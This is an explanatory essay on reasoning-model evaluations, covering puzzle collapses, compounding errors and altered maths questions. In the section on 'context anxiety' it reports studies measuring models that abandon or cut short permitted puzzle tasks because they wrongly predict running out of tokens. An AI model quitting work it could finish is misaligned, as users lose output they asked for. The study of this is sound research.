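The fall in thinking effort might have a similar cause. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI models, argued that the models were showing good judgement by not working through thousands of error-prone moves by hand. That is plausible for Tower of Hanoi but fits the other puzzles less well. Their solutions are much shorter, yet Shojaee and colleagues saw effort rise and then fall in most of their experiments.

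Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often models stop early. They call it "context anxiety" when a model gives up or cuts its work short because it predicts that it will run out of tokens, even though it has enough. They gave six models 30 Tower of Hanoi problems at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks. Other language models then searched the chains of thought for statements that the answer would be too long to write out. The team used these statements to separate failures caused by early stopping from those caused by a lack of ability.

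| Model | Correct with 8 disks | With 10 disks | With 12 disks | Share of failures attributed to early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 8% | 0% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 5% | 0% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34% | 7% | 0% | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 22% | 4% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 16% | 2% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 3% | 0% | 5.1% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were the two main reasoning models in the Apple experiment, and the study attributes most of their failures to early stopping. This supports Lawsen's explanation much better than anything in his own paper does. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely stopped early, and their accuracy also collapsed.

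The percentages in the last column are rough. On 50 chains of thought that people also judged, the detector flagged 21.2% of those they had cleared and missed 20.0% of those they had flagged. A model can also remark that an answer is long and then fail for some other reason.

At 12 disks the remark was sometimes true. The Claude models needed about 25 tokens per move in this answer format, so the full solution would have taken about 102,000 tokens, well over their limit of 64,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2% accuracy at this size is puzzling, because a correct answer should not have fit within that limit. One success in 30 problems would also be 3%, not 2%, so the accuracy figures may not be exact either.

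Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to remove the obstacle, which is more informative than counting remarks about length. They trained a smaller model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on successful solutions whose chains of thought contained no complaint about length. They trained it only on even numbers of disks and tested it on three, five and seven.

With seven disks, the rate of such complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. With five disks, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. If early stopping had been the main reason this model failed at seven disks, cutting it by almost half should have raised accuracy by far more than three percentage points. The team trained only this model, so the larger ones might respond differently.

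### What a zero can hide

Researchers could settle much of this argument by recording more than pass or fail. They could record whether the model made an illegal move, broke off partway through a list of legal moves, gave no list, or claimed that no solution exists. Igbinedion and colleagues told the models to write "No valid solution exists" if that was the case, which makes such a claim easy to recognise.

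An incomplete list should count as a failure if the claim is that the model doesn't finish long tasks when asked. If the claim is that the model can't work out the moves, the researcher should ask it to continue from where it stopped and score the result.

The instructions also have to match the scoring. Lawsen noticed that the Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, while the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution can be far harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instruction may have done extra work that earned no credit. The revised paper's prompt requires only a sequence of moves.

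Reading a few outputs can reveal faults in a test that its scores don't show. Shojaee and colleagues print a chain of thought in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves Tower of Hanoi with two disks and then goes over the same solution six more times. They mark this checking as repetition, but it includes a remark that the goal in the prompt seems to contain a typo, because it shows only disk 1 on the last peg. If the model copied the prompt correctly, at least some of the checking was a sensible response to a garbled question.

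### A program in place of the moves

Lawsen's remaining objection was that models do well in a different answer format. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out the list of moves would have taken more than 300,000. But he gave no scores, and he conceded in a footnote that he had run too few trials for a solid statistical result.

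More trials wouldn't have settled the dispute, because a model that writes a program for the puzzle has shown that it can produce the method, while the original test required it to carry the method out move by move. The standard method for moving a stack of disks is to move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and then move the rest on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. Shojaee and colleagues point out that programs for such puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data.

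The Apple team's own results support this distinction. They put the standard method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that finding the method was not the models' main difficulty. Critics suggested that supplying the method made no difference only because the models had already memorised it, so Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which seems to be less familiar. They again found no meaningful improvement.

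Only the Tower of Hanoi experiment tests whether a model can follow a known series of steps. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the procedure in its prompt is to try each possible move in turn and back up at each dead end. A model that follows this procedure still has to search for the solution, so its failure doesn't show that it can't follow known steps.

The narrower finding from that experiment has held up. The reasoning models in the study became unreliable at writing out a long, exact procedure, even when they were given the procedure. The failures on short River Crossing puzzles need another explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve at least some of those puzzles. Neither result justifies concluding that reasoning models lack general problem-solving skills.

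### Results with newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, among them Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. It reports the same overall pattern, in which accuracy is high on small puzzles and drops, often abruptly, beyond a size that depends on the task.

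Their design leaves some of the old questions open. They accept only complete, valid solutions and count stopping too soon as a failure of reasoning, so early stopping may account for part of the drop. They also describe River Crossing with a variable number of pairs and boat size but don't state which combinations have a solution, although they do give such a condition for a water jug puzzle. Anyone using their River Crossing results should first check the sizes against the 2k − 1 rule.

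Results on Blocks World are more favourable. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on tasks of this kind, often using a chain of thought. The tasks may differ in size and layout from Apple's, so their success doesn't show that the models would pass the original test at every size.

In Igbinedion and colleagues' study, the best result on Tower of Hanoi was o4-mini's 61% with eight disks, and its score fell to 22% with ten. The models in the study all came out in 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones have since replaced them, so we can't tell from these scores where today's best models would begin to fail.

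## Does a collapse on longer problems show a failure to reason?

In the Apple study, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed with nine. A model that knew the method but made rare, random slips would produce much the same drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model's method had stopped working.

### How rare slips produce a steep fall

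Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake makes the whole attempt fail. The model then completes all T steps of a problem correctly with probability p^T.

| Chance of getting each move right | 7 disks (127 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 88% | 77% | 36% |
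| 99.99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if a model's error rate per move stays the same, each extra disk roughly squares its success rate. The square of 18.2% is about 3%, and a model with a 3% chance of success would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time. An error rate of about one move in 150 at every puzzle size might therefore produce the collapse seen in DeepSeek-R1.

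Rare slips don't explain the result on River Crossing, where models failed on a puzzle with only 11 moves. For accuracy to fall to 5% there, a model would have to get about one move in four wrong.

The calculation also does not show how the model gets steps right. A model that had memorised individual moves could follow the same curve as one that understood the puzzle. So it weakens the case that a collapse shows an inability to reason, but it is not evidence that the model can reason.

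### Where the first mistake falls

One way to test the constant-error explanation is to look at where the first mistake occurs in each attempt. If every move carries the same risk of error, a mistake in the first 50 moves is equally likely with eight disks and with twelve. If models go wrong sooner on larger puzzles, the added size must be making each move riskier.

The average position of the first mistake is a poor measure of whether a model's error rate changes with puzzle size. A first mistake can't occur at move 400 in a 255-move puzzle, so even with a constant error rate per move, the average among failed attempts is later on larger puzzles. It's better to compare the share of all attempts that are still correct after a fixed number of moves.

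Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, which could happen even with a constant error rate. A model that gets 99% of moves right would make a mistake before move 50 in 39% of attempts and get past move 100 in 37%, whatever the size of the puzzle. To test whether the error rate changes with size, we would need the full distribution of where first mistakes occur at each size, and with 25 attempts per size we could distinguish only a large difference from chance.

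Even if a model clearly tended to fail sooner on larger puzzles, that wouldn't show that its reasoning had broken down. When a puzzle has more disks, the model also has more to keep track of and usually a longer text to work from.

### An argument first made against language models

The compounding-errors argument, which critics of the Apple paper use to defend the models, began as a criticism of them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a March 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time. Two months later, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) developed the argument with proofs and experiments.

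Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. ChatGPT got 55% of 3-digit by 3-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%, and accuracy fell to near zero as the problems grew. To explain the drop, they suggested that the models might be matching patterns from their training data instead of working through the problem, and that early errors might spread through the later steps.

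Their proof about repeated steps assumes that a model makes a new mistake at each step with probability ε, and recovers from an earlier mistake by luck with probability at most c. As the task gets longer, the chance of a correct answer approaches a limit no higher than c/(c + ε). If ε is 1% and c is 0.01%, that limit is about 1%.

As Dziri and colleagues note, their proof applies to any system that estimates the steps well but imperfectly. That would include a person who knows long multiplication but makes a mistake once in a hundred steps, so the proof doesn't show that transformers lack a method. It also accounts only for recovery by luck, and a model that rereads its work and corrects mistakes has a better chance of recovering.

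Their evidence from the models' written working is more relevant to reasoning. On 4-digit by 2-digit multiplications, a size the model hadn't seen in its extra training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working. This suggests the model often reached the answer some other way, perhaps by recalling it. It also conflicts with the simple calculation, in which one wrong step always means a wrong answer.

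### How newer models multiply

Models have since become much better at multiplication. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve over 90% of 3-digit multiplications without writing any steps, although frontier models still can't solve 5-digit ones that way.

Models that can reason before answering can handle much longer problems. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli asked reasoning models to multiply 7,869 by increasingly long numbers without code, by listing the partial products and adding them up. The curve they fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results implies an accuracy of nearly 100% for five-digit numbers, about 72% for ten digits and about 10% for 20 digits. That model dates from 2025, so newer ones may well stay accurate on longer numbers.

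The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still treats arithmetic as exposing fundamental limits in reasoning. It cites a 2024 finding by Gambardella and colleagues that models can fail to give the last digit of a product while getting the first digit right, even though the first digit should be harder. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (if they are 7 and 9, the product ends in 3). If mistakes came only from errors compounding over many steps, models should get the last digit right most often, so compounding can't be the whole explanation for those models.

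Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, studied the errors that several small models made on 16,991 multiplications. In small Qwen models, wrong digits near the right-hand end of the answer were mostly still odd or even as they should be. Further left, wrong digits were more often off by one, as if a carry had gone wrong. These models seem to compute part of the answer correctly, which fits neither pure guessing nor random slips in a sound method. But all the models tested were small base models (without further training to follow instructions or reason), so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

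### Errors that become more likely along the way

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can carry out a long task that requires no planning. The prompt contained a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn of the conversation, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

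All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier part of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but inserted errors still lowered their accuracy.

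The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Self-conditioning is therefore an unlikely explanation for the Apple results, which came mainly from reasoning models. In a puzzle where one wrong move ruins the attempt, it also can't explain the first wrong move in the final list, because there are no earlier wrong moves in the list to imitate. (Mistakes within a chain of thought might still have a similar effect, which this experiment didn't test.)

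Sinha and colleagues also gave reasoning models many words at once and found the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But numbers can be added in any order, so a model could split the list into groups, which it couldn't do with the moves of Tower of Hanoi.

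They draw a more hopeful conclusion from compounding errors than LeCun did. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, while at 99.9% it has an even chance of finishing 693. An improvement that looks trivial on a single-step test can therefore let the model finish tasks ten times as long.

### A formula for the collapse

Raju and Netrapalli also found that a constant error rate fits the data poorly, and they propose a different formula. They treat the real model as a copy of an ideal transformer that always solves the task, but with slightly wrong settings that make it give some weight to tokens it should ignore. A longer task contains more of these tokens, so the small errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token when the total error crosses a threshold.

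For a task of length c, they give the accuracy a as

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its "lower incomplete" version. In words, the model adds up the squares of q random errors, whose typical size grows in proportion to c, and a is the probability that the sum stays below the threshold. Raju and Netrapalli choose two numbers to match each model's results on each task: r, which reflects the amount of noise per token, and q, which roughly reflects how many wrong tokens compete with the right one.

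They ran about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including reversing lists, adding numbers and Tower of Hanoi, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In Tower of Hanoi, they always used ten disks and varied how many of the opening moves the model had to write. This changed the length of the answer without changing the size of the puzzle, whereas the Apple experiment had changed both.

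They also labelled the disks in random order, so that a model couldn't recite a memorised solution, and supplied a rule for every move. The model writes the move's number in binary and uses the position of the last 1 to find which disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the answers got longer.

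The table compares the published accuracy curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the curve expected from a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 moves.

| Number of moves | Fitted curve | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 200 | 20% | 55% |

The fitted curve stays almost flat at first and then drops faster than a constant error rate would allow. An abrupt collapse can therefore happen even if the model's method doesn't change at that point.

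The good fit alone can't show that accumulated noise causes the collapse and that reasoning does not fail, though Raju and Netrapalli take it as evidence for both. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match many smooth declines, and they report that a version in which the errors grow more slowly with length fits about equally well. The formula also did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. They suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula did fit once they told it to use a single method.

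Two of their experiments are better evidence than the fit. The Hanoi test supports the Apple team's finding that accuracy collapses even when the prompt includes the method. In the other experiment, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite a multiplication problem as a product of polynomials, which labels each digit's position. It did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. We would expect that if the model had been losing track of which digits to attend to, although the new prompt also spelled out the steps in more detail.

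### A million moves without a mistake

If small errors cause the collapse, catching them should prevent it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without extended thinking, and made separate requests for every move.

Each request contained the current position, the previous move and a simple rule. The rule was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, and the software put both in the next request.

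The software discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. For each move, it collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If one reply in 1,000 is wrong and errors are independent, a wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion moves. This gives a 99.9% chance of completing the whole puzzle, compared with practically zero without voting.

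The errors were mostly independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong both times. But one move in the full puzzle took 18 votes to settle, and in the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print for that move, the model mistakes the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

They also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. This is the closest test so far of whether larger puzzles make each move harder, and they didn't for these models, which were given the rule and started fresh at every move. If models do fail sooner on larger puzzles when they write out the whole solution, the growing text is a more likely cause than the number of disks.

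Most of the credit for the million moves belongs to the system. The model applied a simple rule correctly about 999 times out of 1,000, while the researchers supplied the rule and their software kept track of the position and corrected the errors. Splitting the puzzle into stages probably wasn't enough by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when the earlier experiment did that. The result refutes the claim that a system built on language models can't carry out a very long procedure exactly, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could solve the puzzle alone.

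Meyerson and colleagues similarly distinguish execution from insight, the ability to make a plan, and say that they tested only execution. But in a preliminary experiment on multiplication, they also had GPT-4.1 mini decide how to split up the problem. With enough votes, the system solved all the 5-digit by 5-digit problems and 95% of the 6-digit by 6-digit ones. The model deserves more of the credit for these results because it made the plan.

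Voting can also help to diagnose a failure. It removes scattered slips, but it makes results worse if the model consistently favours the same wrong answer. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the right answer will win only 23% of the time. A large improvement from voting therefore suggests that the model could usually get the right answer.

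### Unreliable execution as a limitation

One can accept all of this and still fairly object that a model which can't finish a long task reliably has a serious limitation. A user who needs 1,000 correct steps gains little from a model that understands each of them but gets one wrong. Sinha and colleagues treat execution as a weakness worth studying in its own right, and point out that people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, whereas the accuracy of the models in their experiment declined.

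But the two limitations lead to different predictions. If a model knows the method but makes mistakes in carrying it out, then lower error rates, voting or a tool that checks each step should let it solve longer problems. If it has no method, checking can reject bad answers but can't supply the missing plan. The evidence on Tower of Hanoi mostly supports the first explanation, while a lack of planning is still a plausible explanation for River Crossing.

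One could also define reasoning to require following a rule correctly for any number of steps, much as Jiang and Zhai define competence. By that definition, a model that gets 99.9% of steps right fails to reason, but so does a careful person who occasionally makes a mistake in a long calculation.

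## What does a lower score on altered or hand-picked questions show?

A longer puzzle is harder even for someone who knows the method, so researchers can instead change a question only in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone who can solve the original, such as renaming the people in it. If a model does worse on the altered questions, it may have memorised the originals. This can happen when its training data contains the test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination.

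The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The team, mostly at Apple, tested 25 models on altered questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 school maths problems that require only basic arithmetic. They suggested that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data.

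### From one question to fifty

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. They marked the names and numbers in each question as variables, set a range for every number, and added conditions to keep the answer sensible. A program filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions. The team read ten versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

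They also lengthened some questions and added irrelevant clauses to others. The second row below uses illustrative numbers within the template's ranges.

| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. Some bouncy balls bring the total to 62 toys. How many balls are there? | 14 |
| New names and numbers | Another child has 60 blocks, 45 animals and 25 rings, and the balls bring the total to 250. | 120 |
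| Extra clause that matters | A phone call costs $0.60 a minute at first and $0.50 after 10 minutes. The added clause lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes. What do 60 minutes cost? | $24 |
| Irrelevant clause | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. How many does he have? | 190 |

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

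| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses that matter | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Scores stayed close to the originals when only the names changed, and fell more when the numbers changed. The often-quoted drop of 65% is Phi-3-mini's, and it is measured in percentage points. The model scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and 18.0% on questions with an irrelevant clause added.

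The third column of scores provides little evidence about memorisation, because those questions have more steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that accuracy fell faster with each added clause, which they see as a sign of pattern matching. But one clause can add several steps. For instance, a discount for bills over $10 requires the model to check the total and then reduce it.

### How much of a drop could be luck?

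A score on 100 questions is only an estimate of how well a model does on questions of that kind. If the model's true rate of correct answers is p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 90% on 100 questions, that is 3 percentage points, so any score from about 84% to 96% would be unremarkable. For a true rate of 50% on 30 questions, it is about 9 points.

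Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much scores varied across the 50 sets, given that only names and numbers differed. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, that such variation is to be expected. A model that averages 79% has a standard error of about 4 points per set, so its best and worst scores on 50 independent sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The actual spread was smaller, probably because all the sets share the same templates, and a model solves some of these nearly every time and others almost never.

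Mirzadeh and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper that this objection treats reasoning like tossing a coin. They argued that someone who understands a question should solve it every time, whatever names it uses. Gemma2-9B sometimes failed questions it had solved when the names in them were changed, which is good evidence that details of the wording affected its answers. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot reason, because someone with a sound method can also slip. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people make such slips but believe they are very rare on simple sums, though they did not test any people.

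### Comparing each question with its own versions

Pairing each altered question with its original lets us detect smaller effects than comparing two averages does. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 originals right and 82 of their altered versions. If we ignore the pairing, the eight-point difference has a standard error of nearly five points, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

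Now suppose we know that nine questions went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right. If the alteration made no difference, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. Pairing each question with its altered form helps because the 90 questions with the same result in both forms no longer add noise.

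Mirzadeh and colleagues found a significant difference for most models, but their test treated the score on the original questions as exact. Each model had answered those 100 questions only once, and using 5,000 altered questions doesn't reduce the noise in the original score. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for noise in both scores and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered questions, while one did significantly better. They had no results for individual questions, so they couldn't compare each original with its altered versions and may have missed real drops. When they pooled models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

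Two of their four significant results probably come from errors in the published data. GSM-Symbolic reports the same average (25.6%) and the same spread on altered questions for Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama 3 8B also has the same average as its instruction-tuned version. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested these models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Gemma-7B's drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3, and Llama 3 8B did 7.6 points worse on the altered questions, where it had seemed to do 13.6 points better.

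Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and kept the results for each question. Their analysis allows each template a different difficulty, so in effect it compares each original question with its 50 altered versions. Eight models did significantly worse on the altered versions at the usual 5% threshold. Twenty tests at that threshold would produce about one false alarm even if the changes had no effect, so the team also applied a stricter standard. Only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, met it.

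They conclude that the drop is much less common than GSM-Symbolic implied. But a real drop can fail a significance test, especially with only 100 original questions. In their data, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the altered questions, and scores fell by about five points on average across all 20. These results are not independent, because the models all answered the same questions, but a small drop in most of these models still seems more likely than no drop at all.

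### Were the altered questions harder?

A real drop might also come from harder arithmetic. The template for the toy problem can't produce the original question, because it requires at least 100 toys and 85 bouncy balls, while the original had 62 and 14.

Ivanova and colleagues tested two small models on addition and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three sums in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is about three-quarters the size of the model's 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the gap was only 0.8 points.

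We can't generalise from one template to the other 99, but Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the altered questions were larger overall. Once they allowed for the size of the numbers, four of the eight significant drops in score were no longer significant.

Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the sums that the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B wrote in its answers. They found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. If a typical solution contains three or four sums and one mistake makes the final answer wrong, this difference would lower the score by about two points. That is a small part of the 7.9-point drop they measured for the model, but at least half of the 3.4-point drop that Długosz and colleagues measured.

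Phi-2's large drop disappeared when Długosz and colleagues asked it to write a short program and had a computer do the arithmetic. It then got 63.0% of the original questions and 66.6% of the altered ones right. They attribute the drop to weak arithmetic, but memorisation may have contributed. A model that is bad at arithmetic could still answer the original questions correctly if it had seen them worked out in training.

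### Seeds, prompts and settings

Scores can also change when the questions stay the same. One reason is the seed, a number that determines a model's random choices of tokens. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examine how seeds, prompt format and the way a model chooses its tokens affect scores on reasoning tests.

The two runs of GSM-Symbolic show how large such differences can be. On the same 100 originals, Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 48% in the Apple team's run and 38% in the rerun. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the gap came from different model versions or from small differences in the prompt, such as stray spaces.

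They also changed the eight worked examples that came before each question. Llama 3 8B got 55% of the original questions right with the standard examples, 21% when the same solutions were worded differently, and 16% when the solutions also had headings. It often gave no answer. These changes are much larger than most of the disputed drops, so a comparison is fair only if both sets of questions use identical settings. Even then, a drop that appears with just one prompt format may be due more to the format than to the alteration.

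### Is the irrelevant clause really irrelevant?

Ivanova and colleagues found that adding clauses meant to be irrelevant caused statistically significant drops in score for all 25 models, so the drops are too large to be due to chance. A better objection is that some of the clauses might reasonably affect the answer.

Anyone reading the kiwi problem may wonder why it mentions the small ones if they don't matter. Another example asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items, which is an understandable reading. But a third example asks what Liam should pay *now* for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. For this one, o1-preview used last year's prices, which is hard to defend.

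*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this objection on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, 945 of which were usable. With these, the post reports almost the same drop in scores as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the clauses and kept only the 117 it judged irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

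This test used the GPT-4o version available when GSM-Symbolic came out, so improvements in models can't explain the result, and the choice of clauses mattered more.

However, the filter may have removed difficult clauses along with unfair ones. GPT-5.5 might call a clause ambiguous for the same reason that the clause misleads other language models. It kept a clause about a worker's days off in an earlier month but rejected one about last month's sale price, although both describe the past. Claude Opus, used as the filter instead, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. The drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero with either filter, but neither filter can show which clauses would mislead a person.

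A better check would be to give the questions to people. If many careful readers also subtract the small kiwis, the question is unfair, but if almost none do, the model has made a real mistake.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also have evidence that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. In one condition, the prompt included eight worked examples whose solutions ignored an irrelevant clause. A model that had only misunderstood what the questioner wanted should have learned from them, but Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Both are small models, which may not be good at learning from examples in a prompt, so this test is worth repeating with a current frontier model.

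### Writing new questions

Altering a question is an indirect way to test for memorisation, because the alteration can also make the question harder. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for it more directly with GSM1k, a set of new questions similar to GSM8K in style and difficulty. If a model does better on the old questions than on equally hard new ones, it has probably memorised some of the old ones. Several model families showed such a gap, but the strongest models of the time showed little sign of one.

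The GSM1k team did not release the questions, which helps keep them out of training data. But this also means outsiders can't check whether the two sets are equally hard, and the comparison depends on that.

A program can also generate new questions whenever someone runs the test. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) does this for 44 tasks, from simple sums to Sudoku and Tower of Hanoi. There are so many possible questions that a model is very unlikely to have seen any particular one. The software also avoids two of the faults in Apple's puzzle experiment by skipping puzzles that have no solution and puzzles whose solution would exceed the model's output limit.

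Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of 101 models tested, averaged 56.2% on the hardest group of tasks. This shows that those puzzles were difficult for the model, but not that it had relied on memory elsewhere, since there is no matching set of familiar questions for comparison. Even on a new question, a model could be using a memorised method. Srivastava and colleagues count learning a general method as genuine learning, so by their standard this possibility doesn't need to be ruled out.

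### Questions that a model is known to fail

Some tests contain only questions that a particular model got wrong. The researcher Samuel Bowman has argued that any model, or even a careful person, can score near zero on a test built this way.

Suppose a student answers 10,000 maths questions and gets 100 of them wrong. A test made of those 100 gives her a score of zero, although she got 99% of the full set right. If her mistakes were random slips, she would get about 99 of the 100 right on a second attempt. If she misunderstands percentages and most of the 100 questions involve them, she will do badly again.

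A hand-picked failure shows that a model can fail, but not how often it does. To measure the failure rate, a researcher has to ask new questions of the same kind, chosen without looking at the model's answers. A test built from one model's mistakes is also a poor way to compare models, because it puts that model at a disadvantage.

In the paper *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues tested models on many versions of one simple problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters each brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too.

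The paper reports that the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, broke down dramatically on this problem. Accuracy also varied widely between versions of the problem. The models' results on similar control problems suggested that they had no basic trouble reading the text or numbers.

The variation in scores across versions with different numbers is more informative than a low average. Someone who understands the family relationships should do about equally well whatever the numbers are, so large differences suggest that the models relied on something else. A wrong rule can give the right answer in some versions. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters, so a model that simply repeats the number of brothers will answer correctly. Researchers can prevent this by choosing numbers for which the likely wrong rules give wrong answers.

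But even a consistent failure on this problem would not justify the paper's broader claim that "basic reasoning" breaks down, because all the versions test the same small inference. The models named in the paper are also long out of date.

### Memorisation, distraction or fragile reasoning?

Even after luck, harder arithmetic and ambiguous wording have been ruled out, a lower score could mean that the model memorised the original questions, that an added clause distracted it, or that its reasoning is fragile, working with some wordings or numbers but failing with others that are equally easy.

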